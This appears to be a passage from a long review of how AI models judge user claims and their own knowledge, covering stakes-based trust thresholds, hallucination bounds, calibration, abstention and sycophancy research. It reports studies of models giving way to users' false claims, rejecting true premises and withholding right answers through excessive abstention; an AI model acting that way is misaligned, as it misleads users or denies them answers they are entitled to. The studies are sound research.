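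In the 2024 prompt, Anthropic allowed Claude to be more trusting of claims about employment. If a user claimed to work for a particular company, Claude could help with tasks for that company, even though it couldn't verify the claim. Someone who lies about their employer to get help with a sales presentation gains almost nothing, because Claude would have helped anyway.

### How the stakes change the response

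High stakes don't by themselves make a claim less likely to be true. They should affect what an assistant believes only if they give the speaker a reason to lie or to take more care. But they should always affect how sure the assistant needs to be before acting on the claim.

The confidence threshold for answering questions, *t* = *H* / (*H* + *B*), can be adapted to user reports. Let *B* be the benefit of acting on a report if it is true, and *H* the harm if it is false. Suppose a parent writes that a toddler has just swallowed a button battery. Urgent advice could save the child's life if the report is true, and would send the family on an unnecessary trip to hospital if it is false. If *B* is 1,000 and *H* is 1, the threshold is about 0.1%, so the assistant should tell the parent to get emergency help even if it thinks the child probably swallowed a sweet.

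Suppose a user writes that their doctor told them to double a dose, and asks for a new schedule of tablets. The schedule would save them a phone call if the report is true, but it could poison them if they misheard. With *B* at 1 and *H* at 50, the threshold is about 98%, and an assistant would rarely be that sure of what a doctor said.

High stakes can therefore call for more trust or for less, depending on whether it would be worse to wrongly believe the user or to wrongly doubt them. An assistant that was always sceptical when the stakes were high would question the parent with the toddler.

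The assistant can also look for a quick check before it acts. The pharmacy label should show the new dose, so the assistant can ask the user to read it out. This takes a few seconds and removes most of the risk of a misheard number. With the battery, even a short check could dangerously delay help for the child, so the assistant should give its advice first.

A false claim sometimes harms someone other than the user. A user who says that a colleague insulted them at a private meeting can get advice on how to cope, and the colleague loses nothing if the story is wrong. But if the user wants to make a formal complaint, the colleague could lose their job over a false story and isn't there to answer it. The assistant can still write the complaint in the user's name, but it should keep to what the user saw and heard, and suggest asking others who were in the room.

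### Judging a claim by how it is written

Hume included the witness's manner in his list of things to weigh. An assistant can't hear a user's voice or see their face, but it can notice how a message tries to persuade. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether noticing this helps with claims that a model has no other way to judge.

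The researchers began with 214,646 claims in 51 languages that professional fact-checkers had reviewed. Most of the claims were false or misleading. GPT-4o listed the persuasive tactics in each claim, and the researchers sorted the tactics into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims. Fear, conspiracy and fabrication tended to appear together.

They turned these findings into a briefing and gave it to GPT-4o-mini, whose training data ends in October 2023. The model then rated the believability of claims about eight later events, such as the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore, from 1 to 7. Forty of the claims were true and came from news outlets and official sources. GPT-4o had made up the other 240. The model rated the claims while playing the part of 50 American adults, whose profiles came from real survey answers.

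The researchers separately asked the model for the basis of its verdict on each false claim. It could choose a remembered fact, general knowledge, a resemblance to familiar conspiracy theories, or no reliable basis. General knowledge was enough, for example, to reject a claim that the World Economic Forum implants microchips in people. The model chose general knowledge for 122 of the 240 claims, no reliable basis for 108, resemblance for nine, and a remembered fact for one.

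This is close to the distinction between claims that reasoning can check and claims that it can't. But it relies on the model's own account, and the researchers sorted only the false claims this way. They compared each group of false claims with the same 40 true ones.

Without a briefing, GPT-4o-mini rated true claims 1.27 points above the false ones it could judge from general knowledge, but only 0.28 points above those it had no basis for judging. Guo and colleagues then tried several briefings. One only asked the model to consider whether the claim was accurate, another described the tactics, and a third reminded it that tactics show how a claim is communicated, not whether it is true. The full briefing combined the tactics with the reminder. They repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reported having no basis for judging 105 of the false claims. The average ratings below cover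 the true claims and the false ones that each model reported having no basis for judging.

| Briefing | GPT-4o-mini, true | GPT-4o-mini, false | Gemini 2.5 Flash, true | Gemini 2.5 Flash, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.03 | 3.75 | 5.26 | 4.38 |
| "Is it accurate?" | 3.89 | 3.65 | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Tactics only | 4.20 | 2.90 | 4.82 | 4.38 |
| Reminder only | 4.19 | 3.78 | 5.45 | 4.17 |
| Tactics and reminder | 4.69 | 3.03 | 5.40 | 3.44 |

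Asking GPT-4o-mini to consider accuracy didn't help, as expected if it had nothing to check the claims against. The full briefing widened its gap between true and false claims by 1.38 points, from 0.28 to 1.66. The gain was somewhat smaller, at 1.19 points, for false claims the model could judge from general knowledge.

With the tactics alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash's belief in true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, and its belief in false ones didn't change. It had apparently learned to distrust persuasive writing, which true reports also contain. With the reminder added, it believed true claims slightly more than before and false ones much less. Teaching an assistant the signs of manipulation without this reminder could make it worse at judging claims.

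The researchers also ran the experiment on 749 American adults, each of whom read one of the briefings or none and then rated 20 of the claims. People who had read the full briefing rated true claims 2.28 points higher than false ones, compared with 2.05 for those who had read nothing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gain was 0.42 points on topics that people found unfamiliar (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80) and 0.04 on familiar ones. The briefings didn't make people cynical, since average belief in true claims was almost identical in all five groups, at 5.08 or 5.09.

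The human result is weak evidence that the briefing helps, and the results for the models probably overstate its benefit. GPT-4o wrote 192 of the 240 false claims from prompts that described the same persuasive tactics as the briefing. The models therefore learned to recognise features that the researchers had requested in most of the lies. People who lie without such a guide may be harder to catch.

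The method helps even less with private facts. "My landlord repainted the stairwell on 3 May" contains no persuasion to detect, whether it is true or false. A tenant who writes that the whole building is furious and that a solicitor agrees is appealing to emotion, popularity and authority, but angry people with a good case often do the same.

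## Whether a model can tell what it knows from what it invents

An assistant has to detect that it lacks a fact before it can decline a question, hedge its answer or search for a record. If it can't tell a remembered birthday from an invented one, it will withhold some answers it would have got right and state some invented ones as fact, whichever of these policies its developer prefers.

### Estimating how many facts a model has not seen

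Kalai and Vempala proved a lower limit on how often a model trained purely to imitate text invents facts. Their proof starts from the older statistical problem of estimating what a sample leaves out. Alan Turing's solution, which I. J. Good published in 1953, was to count the items that appear exactly once.

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Einstein's appears many times, but 200 of the statements are the only mention of that person's birthday. This 20% share is called the singleton rate. The Good-Turing estimate is that about 20% of further birthday statements from the same sources will be about people whose birthdays are not in the training set.

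To see why, imagine that the 1,000 statements arrived in random order. The last one was new if its birthday appears nowhere among the other 999. Each of the 1,000 was equally likely to come last, and 200 of them have no match, so the chance that the last one was new is 200 in 1,000. The chance that the next statement will be new should be about the same.

A model that imitates this text perfectly would also produce new birthdays about 20% of the time. But it has no way to work out the real dates, and each person has 364 wrong dates for every right one, so nearly all of the new birthdays will be false. Kalai and Vempala suggest that perhaps half of all posts about who ate what and where appear only once. If so, a model would invent about half of the posts of this kind that it generates.

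Their bound holds with at least 99% probability over possible training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible false claims) − 7/√*n*,

where *n* is the number of training documents. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each document states at most one fact, and that no unseen claim looks likelier to be true than another.

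Miscalibration here means how far the mix of claims a model generates departs from the mix in real text, not how accurate an assistant's stated confidence is. A model that only repeats its training set never invents a birthday. But 20% of the birthdays in fresh text would be new, and none of the model's are, so its miscalibration is at least about 20% and the bound falls to zero.

The last two terms are usually small. With a million documents, 7/√*n* is 0.007. The ratio of facts to false claims is tiny for a sentence such as the one about Alexa Wilkins's lunch, which has a huge number of false variants. For birthdays, though, that ratio is 300/364, or 0.82, which makes the bound useless. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues replaced the ratio with a term that is only 2/364 for birthdays, and extended the proof to cover questions and the reply "I don't know". With a singleton rate of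 20% and a billion training examples, the small terms now total about 0.01, so the model's error rate must be at least 19% minus its miscalibration. They also proved that a perfectly calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20%, so the bound is nearly exact.

Training for prediction tends to make a model calibrated in this sense. If a model gave too much probability to the claims it rates as likely, lowering those probabilities would improve its predictions, so training pushes it to lower them. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, the model was well calibrated after its initial training and less so after reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward preferred answers.

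### A limit on generating, not on abstaining

The bound applies to a model that has to produce text like its training text, which an assistant doesn't have to do. An assistant can answer "I don't know" whenever it has not stored a birthday. It would then be badly calibrated by the theorem's measure, because people write "I don't know" less often, but any confidence it stated to users could still be accurate. Kalai and colleagues therefore call hallucination inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond prediction.

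Bad calibration alone doesn't stop a model from inventing facts. A model that gave 1 January as the birthday of everybody it had not read about would be badly calibrated and wrong about nearly all of them. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved more generally that in Kalai and Vempala's setting, any model that produces statements outside its training data will, with high probability, produce false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. Their lower bound does not weaken as the training set grows, so more text can't remove the problem while the model continues to make new statements about arbitrary facts.

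Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by building training sets with different singleton rates. They mostly used very simple models that generate each item from the previous one alone. They trained each model on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, and the film's director, genre and year, and then had it generate 10,000 more. A generated record counted as a hallucination if it gave the wrong director for the film.

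As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records rose from about 0 to about 50%, half the increase that the singleton rate alone would suggest. This is compatible with the bound because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

Miao and Kearns then held the singleton rate fixed and deliberately miscalibrated the models by repeating as few as 5% of the training examples. The models became overconfident about the repeated facts and produced fewer new ones. Hallucination fell by up to 40% with no loss of accuracy, and the drop was statistically significant in six of the eight set-ups they tested. Developers usually remove duplicate passages from training text, and this result suggests that removing them everywhere can make models hallucinate more.

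The rarity of a fact can't explain every invention. Models have been notorious for inventing titles of research articles, but Kalai and Vempala point out that a real title usually appears in several places, such as its author's CV and various indexes, so their theorem gives no reason for a model to invent titles. One possible cause is that a model has too little capacity to store all its training data.

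### How limited memory makes false claims look true

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) studies a simplified setting in which a model is trained on every true claim and all other claims are false. The model only has to estimate how likely a given claim is to be true. This is difficult because the true claims follow no pattern and the model has a limited number of bits to store each one.

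Suppose a model uses one bit per person to record whether the day of the month they were born on is odd or even. If somebody correctly claims that a woman was born on 3 May, the claim matches the record, but so would 5 May, 17 October and about half of all other dates. A second bit would cut the false matches to about a quarter of the other dates, and *b* bits to about 1 in 2^*b*.

Guo and Li proved that no model can do better than this when true claims are very rare among the plausible ones. They scored confidence with the logarithmic penalty that developers commonly use in training, which is large for confident errors. Under this penalty, a model that is short of memory does best by giving every true claim the same high confidence, giving exactly that confidence to a 1 in 2^*b* share of the false claims, and giving the rest none. The shortage therefore leads to confident errors, rather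 than to forgotten facts or slight doubt about all of them, as one might expect. A confidence threshold can't remove these errors, because any threshold that lets the true claims through also lets through the false claims with the same confidence.

Guo and Li checked this on small networks that had to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The networks gave some strings not on the list the same high confidence as strings that were. When Guo and Li put more weight on recognising the true strings, the networks also accepted more false ones. They also trained an existing language model, Qwen3.5-2B, to recognise 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real book numbers (ISBNs). In both cases it came within 14–22% of the theoretical limit on memory use, so prior training on ordinary text had not let it get around the limit.

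A model can make fewer false matches if it is allowed to miss some true claims. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, worked out how this trade-off depends on memory. Let *a* be the share of true claims that the model accepts, *f* the share of false claims that it accepts, and *R* the information it holds about each fact, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The model's decisions can't reveal more about which claims are true than it has stored. When true claims are very rare, this means that

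*a* ln(*a*/*f*) + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *f*)) ≤ *R*.

Write *h*(*a*) for −*a* ln *a* − (1 − *a*) ln(1 − *a*). The condition then becomes

*a* ln(1/*f*) + (1 − *a*) ln(1/(1 − *f*)) ≤ *R* + *h*(*a*).

The second term on the left is never negative, so the condition still holds without it. Dividing by *a* and solving for *f* gives

*f* ≥ e^(−(*R* + *h*(*a*))/*a*).

If the model accepts every true claim, *a* is 1 and *h*(*a*) is 0, so *f* is at least e^(−*R*). With 2 nats per fact, the minimum is e^(−2), or about 14%. The table gives the minimum for lower values of *a* and the number of wrong birthdays the model would accept if it considered all 364 for one person.

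| True claims accepted | False claims accepted, at least | Wrong dates accepted per person |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13.5% | 49 |
| 90% | 7.6% | 27 |
| 75% | 3.3% | 12 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 2 |

A false-match rate of 14% may sound tolerable, but false claims vastly outnumber true ones. A model that recognised everyone's real birthday with 2 nats per person would also accept 49 other dates for each of them. To get below one wrong date per person without missing any right ones, it would need about 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits, which is the full size of a birthday. So a model can't reliably recognise a birthday without storing more or less all of it. (The formula is exact only when true claims are vanishingly rare, so these figures for birthdays are approximate.)

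Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much capacity a commercial model has for each obscure fact, so the formula can't predict its error rate. That capacity is probably much smaller than the parameter count suggests, because grammar and reasoning use the same parameters. Xu and colleagues show that capacity used to learn rules leaves less for arbitrary facts. Retrieval avoids this limit because the facts are stored outside the model.

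### How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Assigning confidence at random scores 0.5 on average, and perfect separation scores 1.

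The calibrated model described earlier that gave 60% confidence to every answer has an AUROC of 0.5, because every comparison is a tie. The other calibrated model gave 90% confidence to 54 of its 60 right answers and 6 of its 40 wrong ones, and 15% to the rest. A random right answer has a 90% chance of being in the 90% confidence group, and a random wrong answer has an 85% chance of being in the 15% group, so the right answer gets higher confidence in 0.9 × 0.85 = 76.5% of comparisons. Another 22% are ties, which count half, so the AUROC is 0.765 + 0.11 = 0.875.

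Most real models do worse than that on factual questions. The published results that Yona and colleagues gathered clustered between 0.70 and 0.85. One method, which asks a question repeatedly and compares the meanings of the answers, averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4 reached 0.79 at best on medical questions. GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.68 to 0.72 when it wrote biographies, the task closest to recalling details about little-known people.

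With AUROC scores in this range, a model that abstains to avoid errors also withholds many right answers. In Yona and colleagues' simulation of a well-calibrated model, the number of right answers lost in cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% depends on the AUROC. At the initial 25% error rate, the model would answer 750 of 1,000 questions correctly.

| AUROC | Share of right answers withheld | Right answers withheld, out of 750 |
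|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% | 390 |
| 0.85 | about 28% | about 210 |
| 0.95 or more | under 5% | under 38 |

Yona and colleagues found no method that reached 0.95 on questions that depend on knowledge. The number of right answers lost also depends on the target error rate, and a developer who accepted 15% would lose fewer.

Training real models to abstain has a similar drawback. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a test for models that combine their memory with retrieved pages, compared three such models with the versions they were trained from. After training, all three were better at declining when they should, but they also attempted fewer of the questions that had an answer. In one model with 3 billion parameters, the share of questions it correctly declined rose from 35.7% to 89.3%. But after training it attempted only 43.6% of the questions that had an answer, and its accuracy on those questions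 fell from 49.1% to 22.7%.

The trained model also chose poorly which questions to decline. Before training, it had correctly answered 43.2% of the answerable questions it later declined, compared with 49.1% of all answerable questions, so the declined questions were only slightly harder than average. A 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, at 52.4% compared with 57.9%. Training made both models much more reluctant to answer, but whether they declined a question had little to do with whether they would have got it wrong.

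### Whether newer models do better

Yona and colleagues collected results mostly from older models, and at least one newer model has scored higher. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5 reached an AUROC of 0.919. However, the test had only 108 multiple-choice questions, and newer models were not consistently better. GPT-5-nano scored 0.644, well below the older GPT-4.1-nano at 0.873. One model got no score because it answered every question correctly, leaving no wrong answers to separate from right ones.

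A much larger comparison gives less impressive figures. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, asked 33 leading models 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering academic and professional subjects, and had them state their confidence. Discrimination was best on applied and professional subjects, where the average AUROC was 0.75, and worst on formal reasoning and natural science. The first version of the analysis gave the open model GPT-oss-120B a score of 0.53, barely above guessing, because the software reading the replies had filled in confidence values that the model never gave. On its 518 genuine replies, the model scored 0.80.

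Multiple-choice scores may not carry over to questions about birthdays, because the options give hints that a model doesn't get when it has to name a date from memory. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, noticed that some overconfident models stated 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options and 85% when it was not. This raised their AUROC without any real awareness of what they had learned.

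GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA allow a rough estimate for rare facts. When the model declined freely instead of guessing every time, it kept nearly three-quarters of its right answers and avoided nearly three-quarters of its errors. Treating answering and declining as its only two levels of confidence gives an AUROC of about 0.73. A finer scale would probably raise the figure, but perhaps not beyond the range for older models. None of these tests includes the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

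### Whether longer reasoning helps

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, with ordinary models built from the same base models. Each model answered a question, considered how sure it was, and chose one of ten confidence bands from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons.

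The reasoning models did this without being more accurate. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was right less often than its ordinary counterpart (57% against 64%), but its AUROC was higher (0.721 against 0.643). On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the two were about equally accurate, and the AUROC was 0.777 with reasoning and 0.675 without.

The improvement seems to come from considering alternatives. In one example, a model became more confident that the answer was the Athenian statesman Cleisthenes when it recalled that he had created the council of 500. It became less confident when it considered Pericles, and more confident again once it ruled him out. When Yoon and colleagues removed this kind of exploration from the reasoning, calibration got worse.

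Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported less encouraging results in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. They tested four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025, which often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. They then varied how long two of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, could think. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, more thinking raised accuracy by 10.8% and cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy hardly rose, and the gap grew by much more.

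These findings are compatible. Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models with non-reasoning models, mostly on questions where there was some relevant knowledge to weigh. Mei and colleagues gave reasoning models more time to think about the obscure facts in SimpleQA. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking recovers few facts that a model never stored, so the models probably spent most of the extra time on SimpleQA justifying guesses. The SimpleQA result is more relevant to a question about an obscure birthday.

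Asking a model to criticise its reasoning afterwards can reduce some of its overconfidence. Mei and colleagues gave the written reasoning to a fresh session of the model and told it to assess the first answer without changing it. One question was what year the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a splash piece from the sculptor Richard Serra. The model first answered 1961 with 75% confidence, but the correct year was 1969. On review, it noted that the date was a rough guess based on the two men's biographies and cut its confidence to 20%.

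This kind of review improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had started as the best calibrated of the four models. Telling the model to look for flaws reduced the average calibration error, while a neutral request to reconsider increased it slightly.

### Why reasoning training can weaken abstention

A model can detect that it lacks information and answer anyway. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that had no definite answer. In one, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't say how much the dog weighs. Other questions rested on false premises or concerned events after the model's training.

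Two of the models were reasoning versions of ordinary open models, and on average they abstained 24% less often than the originals. They did worse even on maths and science questions, which reasoning training concentrates on. Giving them more time to reason raised their accuracy on answerable questions but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

The reward may be part of the cause. Kirichenko and colleagues tested another family of models, using a copy saved after each stage of training. Abstention got worse after the stage that rewarded answers a program could check. Such a reward favours a definite answer, much as ordinary benchmarks do.

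The reasoning models' written thoughts often contained doubts that their final answers left out. In those cases the model had at least partly detected the problem but failed to act on it. A system prompt describing when not to answer made both reasoning and ordinary models abstain more, which also suggests they had some ability they weren't using.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the same weakness in seven reasoning models and likewise traces it to reasoning training, by comparing the models with versions that had not been trained to reason. The models tended to identify the missing information early in their reasoning, but then kept reasoning for at least as long as they did on questions that had an answer. Training that rewarded efficient reasoning made them abstain more reliably.

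Both studies mostly use questions that visibly lack information needed to answer them. Anyone who reads the question about the dog can see that its weight is missing. "When was Maria Lopez of the bakery born?" looks complete, but the model has no birth date for her in memory. The studies are therefore good evidence that reasoning training can make a model reluctant to abstain, but weaker evidence about whether it makes the model worse at recognizing which facts it has stored.

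### Signals inside the model

Researchers have also looked for that sense in a model's internal activity. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break this activity into simpler components, and found some that indicate whether the model recognises a name as something it can recall facts about. By strengthening or weakening these components, they could make a chat model refuse questions about familiar names, or invent details about unfamiliar ones it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The components therefore help to control whether the model answers, much like the refusal circuit that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

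But recognising a name is different from having stored the requested fact. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, illustrate the difference with two mistakes. A model that has learned nothing about a Brenda Johnston may give Portland as her birthplace, which is a guess. The same model may give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace (he was born in Honolulu) because it has learned a real association between his name and that city, which often appear together in text.

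To sort errors into these two types, Cheang and colleagues blocked the pathway that carries information about the person's name to the point where the model produces its answer. If blocking it greatly changed the model's prediction, the error depended on what the model had learned about that name. They tested two models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on 12,293 questions. Llama-3-8B got 8,787 wrong, and about 16% of those errors were of the Obama type.

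Existing detection methods were good at catching plain guesses, with AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93 for Llama. For errors of the Obama type, they scored only 0.48 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. The model's internal activity looked almost the same whether it was recalling a true fact or following a misleading association. Cheang and colleagues conclude that these signals mainly show whether a model is drawing on its memory, and much less whether the result is true.

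Cheang and colleagues grouped the subjects by how many people visit their Wikipedia pages. In the least visited group, 94% of Llama's answers were plain guesses, 5% were right and only 1% were errors of the Obama type. A model that used its internal signals to decide when to answer could therefore decline most questions about such people and lose few right answers. In the most visited group, 52% of the answers were right, 34% were plain guesses and 14% were errors of the Obama type, so nearly three in ten mistakes about well-known subjects were hard to detect.

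Models also make confident errors about facts they can recall correctly at other times. *HACK* (2025) reports that 9% to 43% of errors on such facts came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and how certainty was measured. Many correct answers came with low certainty, so a strict certainty threshold would have removed them and kept some of the errors. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that the same confident errors recur in different settings, so asking again would often produce the same mistake.

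The results on internal signals come from fairly small or older models, and larger ones may have learned fewer misleading associations or better ways to check them. If the pattern holds, an assistant should recognise that it has no information about a person more easily than it notices a mistake about someone it has partly learned about. For example, a local councillor may appear in a model's training data only in news stories about one town. If a user asks where she was born, the model may name that town as confidently as if the training data had stated her birthplace.

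## How models behave when users insist or report the unexpected

An assistant can give in to a user who insists on a claim without offering new evidence, which is a form of sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering a user against the evidence). It can also make the opposite mistake and deny a true report because nothing in its training data matches it.

A model that has no independent way to check a claim can easily accept a false one or reject a true one. If a user insists that 36 plus 59 is 94, the model can add the numbers again and get 95, however often the user objects. But if a tenant insists that the landlord repainted the stairwell on 3 May, the model has nothing to recalculate, so it has to decide how much to trust the tenant.

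Suppose that tenants who give a date for such work are right nine times in ten. If a tenant says 3 May, the assistant should be about 90% confident of that date. It should stay at 90% if the tenant repeats the date in capital letters, because a tenant who had misremembered would insist just as firmly. A model that gives way under pressure is treating repetition as evidence. The assistant's lack of memory of the work shouldn't change the figure either, since it couldn't have learned of the work in any case. A model that denies the report makes this mistake, because it treats its ignorance of the work as evidence.

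The same model can be both too trusting and too suspicious. In *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), four models that forecast events read a fabricated news article among genuine ones and based their forecasts on the invented event. But when the researchers showed the models each passage alone and asked whether it was fabricated, they flagged at least 92% of the fabricated passages and also 46% of the genuine ones. In a batch of 100 passages with 20 fakes, discarding every flagged passage would remove nearly all the fakes and about 37 of the 80 genuine ones. The models couldn't check events after their knowledge cutoffs, so whether they believed an article seems to have depended largely on what the researchers asked them to do with it.

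### Pushing back without new evidence

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tested whether models give way more often when they are unsure. They put multiple-choice questions on medicine, economics and business to seven models, asking each question 50 or 100 times to see how much the answers varied. They measured the variation as entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the share of tries in which the model chose a given option. If the model always gives the same answer, *H* is 0. If it splits evenly between two answers, *H* is 1 bit.

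The researchers then offered the model a new option, which was always wrong, and asked it to choose between that and its first answer. The table shows how often models switched.

| Subject | Seven-model average, certain (*H* = 0) | Seven-model average, unsure (*H* > 0) | GPT-5.4, certain | GPT-5.4, unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29% | 40% | 17% | 18% |
| Medical treatment | 25% | 35% | 10% | 16% |
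| Economics | 10% | 38% | 6% | 22% |
| Business | 16% | 30% | 14% | 30% |

Guo and colleagues count a switch as pure sycophancy only when the model was certain of its answer. An unsure model that switches may be assuming, as an unsure person would, that the other party knows something. Models were generally more likely to switch if the suggestion was plausible or came from "the attending physician" or a panel of senior economists.

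A model could at least partly work out the answers to all of these questions. Its uncertainty about a private fact is far greater. If its guesses at the stairwell date were spread evenly over the year, their entropy would be 8.5 bits. The trend suggests that the model would adopt almost any date the user gave, which is usually right when the stairwell is the user's own. But it might just as readily adopt a user's guess at a stranger's birthday, even though the user has no better basis for guessing than the model does.

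Some challenges, such as "Are you sure?", contain no alternative answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that these challenges make models abandon correct answers, and that neither challenging a model nor asking it again corrects wrong ones. A user who challenges every answer as a precaution will therefore probably end up with fewer correct answers.

Users can also sway a model on claims that it is able to check. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), researchers gave models exercises that the models could work out and added a user's wrong opinion about the answer. Accuracy fell in every model tested, and it fell most when the opinion came with a plausible justification, taken from a mistake another model had actually made. A careful model could have found the flaw by checking the justification step by step. It can't do that when a user justifies a date by saying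 "I was there", which may be strong evidence or made up.

### Why a less sycophantic model can be more stubborn

Many researchers trace sycophancy to training that rewards answers people like. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that this explanation puts too much weight on pleasing users. In their view, models revise their answers in response to whatever claims they read, including a user's opinions.

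Researchers gave hard multiple-choice questions to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and kept the questions that each model answered correctly. They then added a claim that a particular wrong option was right, and varied the source of the claim. The models accepted the claim somewhat more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, but far more often when it came from an expert, reference work or lookup tool than when it came from the user. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, a model that changed its answer usually sided with the source.

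The researchers also told the models that only a private grader, not the user, would see the answer. The models still adopted the user's mistake about as often, which is hard to explain if they were mainly trying to please the user.

Another test included questions that the models had first got wrong, and the user or a source then suggested the right answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% of the time when it came from a credible source, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 would therefore do much better than Sonnet 5 on a test that measured only sycophancy, but it also rejected many valid corrections.

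Prompting models to be less sycophantic had the same side effect. Shapira and colleagues gave the models system prompts that warned against deferring to users and mentioned no other source. The models then followed users less, but also experts and reference works, and the two drops were closely correlated (0.87 for the four models above).

The researchers looked for a cause of sycophancy inside two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each, they set to zero the 1,000 parameters, out of billions, that contributed most to sycophantic answers. Sycophancy fell and the model's general abilities hardly changed, but it accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When they chose the parameters again using only examples of models following reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same. When they instead used different examples of sycophancy, 70–85% were the same, so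 sycophancy and following reliable sources depend on some of the same parameters but not all.

These were exam questions, so a stubborn model could at least rely on its own reasoning. When a tenant corrects the date of a paint job, the model can't work out the right date by reasoning. Making models less deferential in general is therefore likely to do the most damage with private facts, where the user's word is often the only evidence.

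### False premises in questions

A user can also build a claim into a question, such as "Why did the council close the library in March?" If the library is still open, an assistant that explains the closure has accepted a false premise. Developers have tried to prevent this by having a model extract and check each question's premises before it answers.

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that the methods that caught the most false premises also tended to reject the most true ones. One of their tests used premises about named people, places and works, drawn from the public database Wikidata. Without any documents to consult, Gemini-3-Flash rejected 92% of the false premises and accepted 74% of the true ones. Four small open models rejected 92–98% of the false premises but accepted only 9–26% of the true ones.

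Wang and colleagues conclude that the checkers reject premises they cannot prove. This fits the gap between the models, since a small model has stored fewer facts about named things and can confirm fewer true premises. The small models accepted 32–44% of the true premises when the researchers gave them four relevant passages to read.

Extended reasoning didn't solve the problem of models failing to accept true premises. In questions about cancer, Gemini-3-Flash accepted 33% of true premises without extended reasoning and 22% with it.

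How much these false alarms matter depends on how often users are wrong. The researchers read 100 questions that people had asked chatbots and found a false premise in about 13. If Gemini-3-Flash checked 100 such questions, each with one premise, and performed as it did on the Wikidata premises, it would catch 12 of the 13 false premises. It would also dispute about 23 of the 87 true ones, so roughly two in three of its corrections would be wrong.

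Asking the model to answer the question without any special check gave the best overall results when false premises were this rare. But that calculation treats missing a false premise and making an unnecessary correction as equally serious. A patient who acts on a myth about chemotherapy may be harmed far more than one who receives an unnecessary correction, and the researchers expect false premises to be more common in medicine and law.

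### Whether models separate belief from fact

Someone who says "I believe that we use only 10% of our brains" makes a claim about brains, which general knowledge refutes. They also report what they believe, a specific fact to which they are the best witness.

The KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation) test measures whether models distinguish belief from knowledge. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues described an early version in *Belief in the Machine* (2024), and put 13,000 questions to 24 models for the version published in November 2025. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's belief when it was false than when it was true. The difference was only 1.6% when the belief belonged to somebody else, as in "Mary believes that…".

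In Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), James Zou, who led the study, gives the example of telling ChatGPT that he believes people use 10% of their brains. If he then asks what fraction he believes people use, ChatGPT explains that the idea is a myth instead of answering "10%".

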